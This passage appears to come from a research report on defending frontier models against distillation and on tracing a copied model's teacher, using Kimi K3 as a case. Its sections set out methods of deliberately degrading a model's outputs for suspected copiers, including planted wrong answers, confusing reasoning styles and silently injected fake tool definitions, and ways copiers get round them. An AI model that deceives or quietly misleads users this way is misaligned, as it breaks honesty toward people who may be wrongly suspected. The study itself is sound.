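The provider doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a stand-in, called the proxy. Let $\theta$ be the proxy's weights and $\ell$ its loss on a task that the provider wants to protect, such as solving maths problems. If the proxy took one training step of size $\eta$ on the token $v$, its loss on the task would change by

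$$\Delta(v) = \ell\big(\theta + \eta \nabla \log p_\theta(v)\big) - \ell(\theta)$$

A positive value means that training on $v$ would make the proxy worse at the task. The teacher then draws its next token from

$$p(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{\log p_T(v)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\Delta(v)\right)$$

where $p_T(v)$ is the teacher's usual probability for $v$ after the text so far. The temperature $\tau$ sets how random the choice is, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

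Calculating $\Delta$ directly would take a trial training step and a full run through the task for every token in the vocabulary, at every position. Savani and colleagues found a much cheaper approximation. Let $g = \nabla\ell(\theta)$ be the direction in which the proxy gets worse at the task. For a small step, $\Delta(v)$ is close to $\eta$ times the inner product of $g$ and $\nabla \log p_\theta(v)$. The order of the two vectors doesn't matter in an inner product, so the same number also gives the rate at which $\log p_\theta(v)$ changes as the weights move along $g$. The provider can estimate that rate for all tokens at once:

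$$\hat\Delta(v) = \frac{\log p_{\theta+\varepsilon g}(v) - \log p_\theta(v)}{\varepsilon}$$

This replaces $\Delta$ in the sampling formula, and $\lambda$ absorbs the constant $\eta$. The provider computes $g$ once and keeps two copies of the proxy, one ordinary and one slightly worse at the task. At each position it runs both and gives a bonus to any token to which the worse copy assigns a higher probability than the ordinary copy does.

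In the first section's example, the logits were 2 for "water", 1 for "food" and 0 for "milk". Suppose that $\lambda\hat\Delta$ is −0.5 for "water", +0.5 for "food" and 0 for "milk". At a temperature of 1, the probability of "water" falls from 66.5% to 45%, that of "food" rises from 24.5% to 45%, and that of "milk" rises from 9% to 10%.

Savani and colleagues used an open 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek as the teacher and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the proxy. The student was a Llama model about the same size as the proxy, so the damage had to carry over to another model family. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

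"Antidistillation Sampling" compares its method with simply raising the temperature until the teacher's text becomes bad training data. Pushing the student below its accuracy before distillation required a temperature so high that the teacher's own accuracy fell to 20%. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher could still reach 70%.

### Paraphrases, planted errors and shorter replies

A provider could also try simpler changes that need no proxy. Jiang tested several in the experiment from the first section. Removing the working from replies more than halved a student's maths score. In other versions, a second model paraphrased the teacher's replies, the teacher deliberately gave plausible wrong answers to some prompts, or the provider cut replies off at a fixed length. The table shows the most drastic version of each change.

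| Change to the replies | Student's maths score | Student's Python score | Student's conversation score (out of 10) | Average loss of quality for honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | None |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |

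Chance could explain most of the differences in maths and Python, apart from the maths score without working. The Python test has only 164 problems, so a rise from 91.5% to 93.9% is four more correct programs. The conversation score did fall steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. But with 30% wrong answers, honest users' maths results got worse by almost a quarter, while the student lost about one percentage point.

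Paraphrasing had the worst trade-off. It gave no protection, and the paraphrasing model sometimes broke the code it rewrote, which lowered honest users' Python results by almost 12%. Jiang suggests that a student model can learn just as much from a rewrite if it stays correct and keeps the same information, and concludes that changing a model's output is generally not enough to prevent distillation.

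The results may understate the effect of these changes. Jiang's student was already a capable model, so its scores include skill it didn't learn from the teacher. If it could solve 60% of the maths problems before training, ordinary replies would have added 7.8 points and shortened ones 4.4. Cutting replies at 512 tokens would then have blocked over 40% of the gain, even though the final score fell by only 5%. Jiang also used just one teacher and one student, both from the Qwen family.

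Jiang tested the simplest possible copier, who sent each prompt once and trained on whatever came back. A copier who checked answers could throw out many of the planted errors. Jiang didn't test antidistillation sampling.

### How much the copier can do

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested it in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* and found that the result depends on assumptions about the copier. They describe a copier by three things.

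The data budget is the number of different prompts the copier has. Someone who wants to copy a model's knowledge of a small country's tax law may have only 200 good questions, and can't easily get more by paying for more API access.

The query budget is the number of requests the copier can send. If the budget is 1,000 requests and the copier has 200 questions, it can ask each one five times and keep the best reply. If it has a million questions, it has to choose which ones to ask.

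The third is the interface profile, which covers what the API lets customers send, what the provider does to a reply and what the customer receives. For example, some APIs let customers write the first words of the model's reply, which is called prefilling.

Libon and colleagues repeated the original GSM8K experiment with the same models and 5,231 prompts, concentrating on settings where the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems. According to their summary of the original result, the defence lowers the student's accuracy by about 40% in those settings and the teacher's by 20%.

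Their first attack needed no extra requests. Antidistillation sampling often makes the teacher repeat itself, so they deleted the repeated passages before training the student. This alone made the student more accurate than it had been before distillation in all of these settings. The original comparison had assumed that the copier would not notice anything odd about the data.

Next they allowed more queries and asked the teacher again when its answer was wrong. At the three weakest of the five strengths of the defence they tested, making twice as many requests as there were prompts almost fully restored the student's accuracy. This works well for school maths, where the copier can look up the right answer, but would be harder for legal memos.

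They argue that a test should allow the copier at least as many requests as an honest user would need, since an honest user who gets a wrong answer will also try again. If the teacher has a 70% chance of solving each problem, a user needs on average

$$\frac{1}{0.7} \approx 1.43$$

requests per problem, so the copier should get about 7,500 requests for 5,231 prompts. In practice some problems are much harder than others, which raises the average. A stronger defence makes more answers wrong, so it also entitles the copier to more requests. With budgets set this way, the student recovered almost completely at the higher strengths.

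Finally, they changed the interface and started every reply with the word "First". This added about 5 percentage points to the student's accuracy, and with enough requests the student almost fully recovered at all five strengths. A plausible first word seems to keep the rest of the reply on track. DeepSeek's API supports this technique, called prefilling, but Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

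Libon and colleagues didn't vary the data budget or try to find the strongest possible attack. They warn that providers who rely on such a defence without specifying the copier may be worse off than those with no defence, because the apparent protection can keep them from looking for something better. Reinforcement learning may be another way around such a defence. Javaheri and colleagues included antidistillation sampling at three strengths in their work on this, though their student was a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters.

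### Linking the replies of many accounts

Antidistillation sampling changes the teacher's probabilities, which makes its answers worse. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) keeps the probabilities the same and changes only the random numbers used to pick each token.

Their provider sorts questions into groups by meaning and counts how many each account has asked from each group. The seed for the random numbers depends only on the group and the count. A single account gets fresh random numbers every time, so its replies follow the same probabilities as before. But if 50 accounts each ask their first question about the same problem, they all get the same random numbers and probably very similar replies. A copier who spreads requests over many accounts to avoid detection therefore collects many near-duplicates.

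For many kinds of model, the gap between a student's performance on its training data and on new data shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of independent examples. If $K$ accounts each send $T$ requests, $n$ is normally $KT$. In the extreme case where every account gets the same replies, $n$ is only $T$, and the gap is $\sqrt{K}$ times as large, or about seven times as large for 50 accounts.

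When the questions fall into $N$ different groups, Diao and colleagues prove a bound with $NT$ in place of $KT$. This bound guarantees a clear loss for the copier only if $N$ is much smaller than $K$. Alibaba used more than 3,500 accounts at the peak of its campaign, so questions from 10,000 groups would have made the guarantee useless. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that their method works better against narrow copying of one skill than against broad copying.

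The test used a large Qwen model as the teacher. The copier asked each question in ten different wordings. Similar questions shared a seed 70% of the time, to imitate a provider that sorts questions imperfectly. The last column below compares how much the students improved after training on linked replies and on ordinary ones.

| Task | Student | Accuracy before training | After ordinary replies | After linked replies | Share of the gain that remained |
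|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 64% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 74% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 61% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 81% |
| Python (HumanEval) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 56% |

The paper's discussion gives smaller gains on GSM8K after linked replies than the accuracies it lists imply. For the Llama student, for example, it gives a gain of 11.2 points, but the accuracies imply 19.1.

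The students kept more than half of what they would otherwise have gained. A copier with many different problems could also ask each one only once and so receive few linked replies. Diao and colleagues discuss two other ways around the method but didn't test them. A copier could send all similar questions from one account, or reword them until the provider put them in different groups. Either would require working out how the provider sorts questions, which they consider difficult but not impossible.

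### Deleting influential sentences

A copier who recognises altered replies can discard them or ask again, so *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) looks for changes that are hard to notice. The changes made by antidistillation sampling are easy to notice. Its average trace contained about 600 repeated tokens, and about 59% of the trace had no meaningful content.

Hartman and colleagues' own method edits the reasoning after the teacher has finished. Earlier research had found that a few sentences in a trace strongly influence everything after them. They find these sentences by measuring which ones the model's attention keeps returning to many steps later. They then delete up to a set number, starting with expressions of doubt such as "Wait, I made a mistake", followed by plans and self-checks. They keep the problem statement and the final answer, so the teacher's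 accuracy doesn't change.

They tried the method with two teachers, the DeepSeek model from the earlier experiments and Google's Gemma 3 12B, and four small students from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The tasks were mathematics and a broad set of exam questions. In general, the more sentences they deleted, the less the students learned. A separate comparison with random deletions suggested that the choice of sentences matters.

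The edits were sometimes noticeable, though. A language model rated the text for coherence, fluency and completeness. On MATH, it gave untouched traces 4.62, traces with five deletions 4.34 and traces with up to thirty deletions 2.56. On the shorter GSM8K solutions, thirty deletions lowered the rating from 4.89 to 1.06, probably because hardly any reasoning was left.

A copier could also measure perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts a text. On MATH, five deletions raised perplexity by 24%, while antidistillation sampling never raised it by more than 7%. But the edited traces stay closer to the original wording, so a person might well miss changes that a simple program would find.

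Hartman and colleagues tested an attack in which the copier asks each question four times and keeps the longest reply, hoping that it has lost the fewest sentences. This didn't help against sentence deletion and sometimes made the student worse. A similar attack that also removed repetitions clearly weakened antidistillation sampling. Neither attack tries to restore missing steps, but a copier might have another model write them, much as DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers.

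### A confusing style for suspected copiers

Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, would change replies only for users whom the provider already suspects. They build on earlier evidence that students learn a lot from the style of a teacher's reasoning. Their provider uses steering vectors, which also helped to explain how hidden traits pass between models, to push the teacher into one of four styles: loose notes, a digression into an irrelevant problem, a false start that it later corrects, or heavy jargon. If $h$ is the model's activation at some token and $v$ the vector for a style, the altered activation is

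$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, the push is always a tenth as long as the activation. Adding the push takes almost no extra computation, whereas antidistillation sampling has to run the proxy twice for every token. With a 3-billion-parameter proxy and a 7-billion-parameter teacher, that nearly doubles the computation, though the proportional increase would be much smaller for a very large teacher.

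The teacher was again Gemma 3 12B. With the four styles mixed, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 9% to a little over 11% for three of the four students. On the competition problems, accuracy fell by just under 6% to about 12%. Qwen3-8B, a strong student, lost only 6% to 7% on either test. The effect was much smaller on multiple-choice questions. Digressions did the most damage on GSM8K, where on their own they cut one student's accuracy by up to 32%.

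Ngo and Chattopadhyay also tried to defeat their own method. An older paraphrasing program didn't remove the effect. But when they asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which anyone can download, to delete irrelevant passages and rewrite the rest in a plain tone, the students learned well again. The digressions, false starts and jargon even became easier to learn from than the loose notes, perhaps because they were longer and gave the rewriting model more detail to keep.

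The method also needs a very good detector. The student did clearly worse when at least 75% of its training replies had an altered style, but at 50% or less it did about as well as with ordinary replies. So if the provider missed half of a copier's accounts, the altered replies sent to the rest might have little effect.

### What honest users would read

At the strong end of the range Libon and colleagues studied, the teacher solved 70% of GSM8K problems, compared with the 88.9% that Hartman and colleagues measured for the same teacher without any defence. The share of wrong answers therefore rises from about 11% to 30%, which few paying customers would accept.

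Even right answers can come with useless reasoning. Savani and colleagues published an example from a setting with about 71% accuracy, in which the model had to calculate a painter's sales. The model repeated the word "fiber" in its reasoning, wrote that it could only help with a certain kind of software request, and then gave a correct solution. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes more cases of this kind, including reasoning that mixes languages. A benchmark that scores only final answers would count these cases as successes.

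A less visible drawback of the deletions is that the edited trace would make the model look more certain than it was. The deletions first remove sentences that express doubt or a plan to check something, and a reader needs those sentences to decide whether to trust the answer.

If a provider already withholds its model's reasoning, users wouldn't see the traces that antidistillation sampling damages. The method could then serve as a second defence, because any reasoning that leaked would already be poor training data. But an agent rereads its earlier reasoning at each step, so damaged reasoning might also make the agent perform worse.

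Changing the style only for suspects spares most users the altered replies, but a wrongly suspected customer might be worse off than if they were banned. A banned customer would at least know about the ban, but the altered replies are meant to look genuine, so the customer might struggle with digressions and false starts for weeks without learning why. Ngo and Chattopadhyay didn't measure this harm. If Moonshot relays its customers' questions to Claude, as Anthropic says it did, those customers would get the altered replies too.

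Linking accounts does not harm a single user, but it can affect groups. Two pupils who each ask for an essay on the same topic for the first time might hand in nearly the same text. Diao and colleagues note that researchers who test a model from many accounts would see less variety than the model really has. They propose giving such users separate access without linking.

Users may not know when a provider uses such methods. Libon and colleagues cite an analysis of leaked Claude Code source code, which reported that Anthropic's API silently added invented tool definitions to some sessions. They classify this as a defence against distillation. A student model trained on those sessions would learn about tools that don't exist.

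### Whether defences remove the incentive

*Countering Model Distillation* (2026), by the American think tank RAND, argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they make distilling much more expensive or the copies much worse. Suppose a copy is worth $100 million to a company and costs $1 million to make. If a defence raises the cost tenfold and halves the copy's value, the company still comes out $40 million ahead. These numbers are invented, but even the higher estimate for 10,000 reasoning traces from GPT-6.2 Astra was $1.4 million.

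The think tank RAND suggests that governments might need broader policy tools, and *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, finds significant gaps despite the industry's investment in technical defences. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, reports that a US House committee unanimously passed a bill that would use export controls and sanctions against foreign companies that systematically copy American models. It warns that a badly drafted law could criminalise ordinary academic benchmarking. Existing law offers less help. LawAI thinks the use of coordinated proxy accounts is the best argument for calling mass distillation trade secret theft, but doubts that the argument succeeds.

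Sanctions also discourage copying by making it more expensive. Beyond paying for API requests, a company could lose access to chips or foreign markets, but a government first has to prove who did the copying. Sharing information about attacks and helping companies monitor misuse, which Toner recommended to the Senate, are less drastic and would also help against other threats.

The best reply to RAND is that a defence can be worth having even if copiers keep trying, because a copy loses value with time. Diao and colleagues make this point about their own method. A copier who can't gain much from extra accounts must either send more requests from each one, which makes detection more likely, or take longer, which reduces the advantage of catching up quickly. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in less than three months. At that pace, a copier who needed 625 days to collect enough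 reasoning, as calculated earlier for GPT-6.2 Astra, would end up imitating a model that OpenAI had replaced several times.

This argument is stronger for measures that stop extraction than for altered replies. Antidistillation sampling at its weaker settings made a copier send about twice as many requests, which would have lengthened Zhipu's 17-day campaign to 34 days. A copier could overcome the confusing styles just by having a free model rewrite the text.

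## Looking for the teacher in a finished model

A copier who gets past a provider's defences usually releases the resulting model, and outsiders can then examine it for signs of its teacher. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, may be one such model. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Michael Kratsios of the White House science office accused the company of training it on the best outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Moonshot denied creating the model by distillation.

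Anthropic's account records are private, so outsiders can't use them to settle the dispute. But Kimi K3 is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run experiments on it.

### What Kimi K3 did with Claude's opening words

Panfilov and colleagues tested six open-weight models on 90 problems, 12 from a mathematics competition and 78 from a programming site, using some of the hidden reasoning they had recovered from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They started each model's reasoning with the first four words of Claude's or GPT's reasoning and let the model continue. For comparison, they also ran each model with no added words, with four words from its own earlier attempt, and with four words from Kimi K2.5, an older Moonshot model.

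The researchers then removed the four borrowed words and used a simple classifier to try to distinguish the continuations from the original Claude or GPT reasoning, based on short sequences of characters. The classifier's score, the AUC, is the chance that it ranks a random pair of texts, one from each source, in the right order. A score of 1 means it ranks every pair correctly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

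They also listed the forty phrases of one to three words that were most characteristic of each model. If $A$ and $B$ are two such lists, their overlap is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two lists that share 12 phrases contain 68 different ones between them, so the overlap is 12/68, or 18%.

| Model | Opening words from | AUC without and with them | Phrase overlap without and with them |
|---|---|---|---|
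| Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.99, 0.97 | 0%, 18% |
| Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.97, 0.93 | 18%, 19% |
| GLM-5.2, from Zhipu | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.99, 0.94 | 0%, 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Either | At least 0.98 throughout | At most 5% throughout |
| Inkling, from the US company Thinking Machines | Either | At least 0.98 throughout | At most 5% throughout |

The shifts in AUC are small. Even after Claude's opening words, the classifier could tell Kimi K3's reasoning from Claude's in 97% of pairs. The shared phrases were a few mannerisms, such as variations on "let me reconsider" for Claude and hedges like "perhaps" and "likely" for GPT. Kimi K3 used the GPT hedges without any prompting. It also used some of Claude's phrases after an opening from Kimi K2.5, so they can appear without Claude's opening words.

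Another experiment compared visible answers to 30 difficult exam questions. This time the researchers gave Kimi K3 and Inkling the first 1% of Claude's reasoning, often only a few words. For one geometry problem these were "This is a known", which both Claude and Kimi K3 continued with "AIME problem" (the AIME is a mathematics competition). The researchers compared the start of Claude's answer with up to 100 answers from Kimi K3 and kept the closest match. On science and mathematics questions, Kimi K3's overlap with Claude in short word sequences rose from 0.16 without Claude's opening to 0.31 with it. Inkling's rose only from 0.21 to 0.22.

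To check whether Kimi K3 would imitate any model, researchers gave it openings from Inkling. The overlap between its science answers and Inkling's rose only from 0.34 to 0.36, which could be chance. Both figures are higher than the 0.31 it reached with Claude, so the suspicion about Claude rests on the increase in overlap rather than its final level.

Panfilov and colleagues also asked whether Kimi K3 had memorised Claude's hidden reasoning. They found no evidence that it had, calculating that it would need about ten billion attempts to reproduce 16 tokens of that reasoning word for word. Given Claude's opening words, it would need only about 400,000 attempts to reproduce 16 tokens of Claude's visible answer. On ten competition problems, Kimi K3 could reproduce 16 tokens of an answer from GPT-5.6 Sol in as few as 100 attempts, without seeing any of GPT's reasoning. No other model tested would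 do so within 100 million attempts. This result may be the hardest to dismiss, though ten problems is a very small sample.

The researchers caution that none of this proves distillation. They had few traces, which might contain errors, and they ran the models through several companies' servers, whose settings they didn't control. Their openings came from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, not from Fable, the model Kratsios had accused Moonshot of copying.

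### Other ways to acquire the same habits

Moonshot and Anthropic probably trained on many of the same web pages, including published solutions to competition problems. Shared data could explain similar answers, but it doesn't easily explain why Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 moved towards Claude while Inkling and DeepSeek-V3.1 didn't, since the developers of the last two presumably train on web data too.

Claude's text is also on the web. Panfilov and colleagues found thousands of published agent sessions, and providers returned reasoning in plain text before they began to hide it. A model trained on a large sample of recent web pages and code could therefore acquire some of Claude's habits even if its developer never opened an account with Anthropic. How strongly the habits appear would depend on how recent the sample is and how well the developer filters it.

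The text could also have come through a third model. If one company trains on Claude's replies and publishes its model, another can train on that model's replies and pick up the same phrases. The second company might not know where the phrases came from.

Kimi K3 may also just be easily influenced by openings. Its reasoning changed more after openings from Kimi K2.5 than after openings from GPT, although it didn't become much more like Kimi K2.5's reasoning. A few words were enough to produce most of the shift towards Claude, and more words added little. This suggests that the opening cues a style the model can already produce, but it doesn't show where the model learned that style.

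The results for DeepSeek provide little evidence about its recent conduct. The model in the table dates from 2025, so it can't have been trained on anything DeepSeek collected in the July 2026 campaign that Anthropic described.

Most of all, the comparison lacks a scale. Nobody knows how far a model trained on Claude's reasoning would move after four words, or how far an otherwise identical model would move without that training. Anthropic could find out by training both.

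### Comparing a model with its earlier version

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect model with an earlier version of it. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also provided funding.

The investigator first draws up a list of possible teachers and asks each of them the same public questions. The suspect doesn't answer these questions. Instead, the investigator feeds it each teacher's reply and measures how well it predicts the text. Let $\ell_S(y)$ be the suspect's average loss per token on a reply $y$, and $\ell_R(y)$ the loss of the earlier version, called the reference. The score is the improvement:

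$$f(y) = \ell_R(y) - \ell_S(y)$$

The investigator averages this over each teacher's replies and picks the teacher with the highest average. An example with invented losses shows why the reference matters:

| Text from | Loss of the earlier version | Loss of the suspect | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Teacher B | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

B is more likely to be the teacher, because only B's text became much easier for the suspect model to predict between its earlier and current versions. The suspect predicts A's text better than B's, but so did the earlier version, probably because A's plain style is easy for any model to predict.

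To test the method, Rawat and colleagues trained each small student on about 1,000 replies from one of three teachers and kept the 19 students that had improved. The method picked the right teacher out of four candidates for all 19. Without the reference, the suspect's loss picked the right teacher for only two. In one student, the signal appeared after 32 training examples. The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates as the teacher of seven published models.

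The method got those seven right using R1's full reasoning, but got none of them right when the researchers used only its final answers. An outsider who suspects that Kimi K3 learned from Claude lacks Claude's full reasoning, because Anthropic shows customers only summaries of it. Anthropic has the full reasoning and could run the test, but the public would then have to trust the accuser's result.

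The method is also less reliable when the investigator doesn't know whether any of the candidates was the teacher. The investigator then names a teacher only if the highest score beats the second-highest by a minimum margin. A margin chosen using the 19 students gave the right verdict in 85.5% of cases with those students, but only 53.6% of cases with the published models.

Rawat and colleagues then set the margin separately for each test and required the result to hold on two sets of questions. With a margin based on other students of the same teachers, the method detected 13 of the 19 and made no false accusations when the true teacher was missing from the list. With a margin based only on students of other teachers, it accused an innocent candidate in 5 of 19 cases. Anyone using such a test to accuse Moonshot of copying Claude would therefore first need models known to have learned from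 Claude.

A teacher's instructions can hide the signal as well. When the researchers had a Llama teacher answer in a special format, accuracy fell from 100% to 50%. It rose to 75% when they showed the candidates a few of the student's answers so that the candidates would write in a similar style. Rawat and colleagues didn't test what happens when a second model rewrites the teacher's text before training, an obvious step for a careful copier.

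They also tried the method on open disputes. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying one of its models to build R1, according to the Indian Express. With an old DeepSeek model as the reference, OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model QwQ-32B-Preview both ranked near the top of the list of possible teachers for R1. R1 was the best match for the later QwQ-32B. If all these links are real, some of o1's habits could have reached QwQ-32B through R1, even if QwQ-32B's developer never queried o1. The researchers call these results preliminary.

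The researchers found another possible trace of o1 in unusual Unicode characters, which o1 uses more often than most models. Students trained on o1's text predict these characters better than they predict plain replacements, and R1 showed the same pattern. Three models that the researchers didn't expect to have learned from o1 also showed a small effect, so they treat the pattern as a clue rather than proof.

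### When the earlier version has already learned from the teacher

An older Kimi model would be the natural reference for Kimi K3, but it might have learned from Claude too. Anthropic says Moonshot was already collecting Claude's replies before February 2026. If the older model did learn from Claude, it would also predict Claude's text well, and Kimi K3's improvement over it could look small.

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by examining twelve public models that various groups had built by further training two students of DeepSeek-R1. The paper also introduced SCOUT, a method that needs only ordinary replies from the suspect model and the candidate teachers.

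SCOUT ignores the words and looks at grammar. It turns "the model repairs the code" into "article, noun, verb, article, noun" and counts such sequences of three to five words. The average counts for each candidate teacher form its profile, after SCOUT has discarded the patterns that all candidates use about equally often. For each question $i$, let $\delta_i$ be the distance between the suspect's reply and the profile of candidate $k$, and let $\mu_i$ be the average distance of the other candidates' replies from the same profile. Over $N$ questions, the score is

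$$Z_k = \frac{1}{\sigma_k N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\delta_i - \mu_i)$$

where $\sigma_k$ is how much the other candidates' distances vary. A strongly negative score means that the suspect is much closer to that candidate than the candidate's rivals are. This does the work of a reference model, because a candidate with a very ordinary style is close to everyone and gains nothing from it.

The table shows how many of the twelve models each method traced to R1, on two sets of maths questions and two sets of everyday ones.

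| Method | Maths | Everyday conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Rawat's method, with a reference from before the distillation | 12 and 12 | 0 and 4 |
| Rawat's method, with a reference that had already learned from R1 | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
| SCOUT | 12 and 12 | 12 and 12 |

SCOUT also correctly found no link to R1 in the two base models from before the distillation. Most of the twelve distilled models had since gone through reinforcement learning or similar training without more text from R1, so traces of a teacher model can survive a good deal of later training.

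But all twelve had the same teacher and came from the same two small students. Other teachers may have a less recognisable style. Jang and colleagues also warn that successive releases of one model, or models distilled from each other, may write too similarly for SCOUT to tell apart. It might link Kimi K3 to the Claude family without showing whether the text came from Opus, Fable, or another company's copy of either.

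*Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) describes ATLAS, another method that works from text. ATLAS attributed two students of GPT models to the GPT family, even though one was built on Qwen and the other on Llama. The paper also applies ATLAS to recent commercial models whose teachers, if any, are unknown. For those models, it can only show which family each one most resembles.

### Finding questions the student has seen

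Another approach checks whether a student was trained on particular questions. In *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025) look for benchmark questions in a student's training data, because these would inflate its scores. They assume the investigator has the question but not the teacher's answer.

They noticed that a distilled student answers questions from its training set with great certainty, giving nearly every token it writes a probability close to 1. On new questions it hesitates more often. Their score takes the tokens near the start of the reply whose probability $p_i$ falls below some high value $\tau$, and averages the shortfalls:

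$$s = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \max(0,\ \tau - p_i)^{\alpha}$$

Here $M$ is the number of tokens examined, $E$ is the number that fall below $\tau$, and $\alpha$ adjusts how much large shortfalls count. Suppose $\tau = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 1$. If the student gives four tokens the probabilities 0.99, 0.98, 0.85 and 0.99, only one falls short, by 0.05, and the score is 0.05. If the probabilities are 0.99, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95, the shortfalls are 0.30 and 0.10, and the score is 0.20. The lower score suggests that the student has seen the question before.

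On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on a set of reasoning examples, the method had an AUC of 0.918. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of new questions, it caught 47% of the questions the student had seen. That is too weak to prove anything about a single question, but an investigator can test many. The method would flag about 470 of 1,000 questions the student had seen and about 10 of 1,000 new ones.

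Zhang and colleagues didn't design this method to identify a teacher, and it can't do so alone, because any model could have written the answers. A provider could make it more useful by testing questions from its own records. For example, Anthropic could check whether Kimi K3 seemed more certain about unusual prompts that suspicious accounts had sent to Claude than about similar prompts that nobody had sent. Shared web data wouldn't explain a large difference if the prompts had never been published.

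Some of them could still have an innocent explanation. If Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic says, it had those requests in its own logs and could have trained on them with answers from its own model. Prompts that Moonshot's staff had written for Claude would be better evidence. It is also unclear whether the effect would be visible in a model as large as Kimi K3, where a few thousand questions are a tiny part of the training data.

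### Watermarks that survive training

A provider can prepare for such a dispute by marking its model's text in advance. In one common kind of watermark, a secret key and the previous token determine which half of the vocabulary is "green" at each position, and the model slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice this preference, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens.

A student trained on marked text can pick up the same preference. Sander and colleagues described this in 2024 and called watermarked text "radioactive", because it leaves a trace in whatever trains on it. If a student writes $n$ tokens and $G$ of them are green, the number of standard deviations above chance is roughly

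$$z = \frac{G - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

Suppose the student picks green tokens 52% of the time. Over 100 tokens, that gives a $z$ of 0.4, which is too low to distinguish from chance. Over 10,000 tokens, the same rate gives a $z$ of 4, which an unmarked model would reach by chance about once in 30,000 tests. None of the similarity methods lets a tester calculate the risk of a false accusation this precisely before the test.

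But such watermarks can often be weakened or removed while training a student, according to a 2025 paper by Pan and colleagues that Rawat and colleagues cite. A copier could probably also weaken the mark by having another model rewrite the text first, since the mark consists of word choices. Watermarking also can't reveal copying from text that a provider sent out before adopting it.

Even a watermark that survives shows only that the student learned from the provider's text, not whether the developer extracted that text through false accounts, bought it from a reseller or found it on a public website. A provider could narrow this down by using a separate key for accounts it already suspects. If the student produced that key's green tokens more often than chance would predict, its training data must have included replies sent to those accounts.

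### What the hacking tests say about copying

UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI models, examined Kimi K3 within a week of its release, for a different reason. They wanted to know how well it could carry out cyberattacks and whether its safeguards would stop it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results of their joint test.

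| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for exploiting 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws for which the model gained full control | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this doesn't guarantee success against a real company, but it does show some ability to attack small, weakly protected systems. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, but the versions on sale have them on.

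The assessment doesn't discuss distillation, but The Decoder argues that the results fit the accusation. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a dataset of Claude's replies would contain few answers to them. A student model trained on it could do well at general programming and still be poor at writing exploits, as Kimi K3 was.

The explanation is possible, but the test can't distinguish it from simpler ones. Kimi K3 might be a weaker model, which would show most clearly on hard tasks such as gaining full control of a program. Moonshot might also have put little effort into hacking skills. Anthropic says that a distilled model can help with dangerous cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges hardly touch on them, which partly counts against the explanation. The score isn't evidence for or against distillation if a weak result can be explained by the classifiers working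 and a strong one by skills carrying over.

The missing safeguards have the same problem. A student often doesn't inherit its teacher's refusals, but a developer who trains a model from scratch can also choose not to add any. A more informative test would compare Kimi K3's performance on hacking tasks that Claude refuses with its performance on equally hard tasks that Claude doesn't refuse. A much larger gap on the refused tasks would give The Decoder's explanation some support. UK AISI planned to run its own narrower cyber tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were public, which could at least show more precisely where the model is weak.

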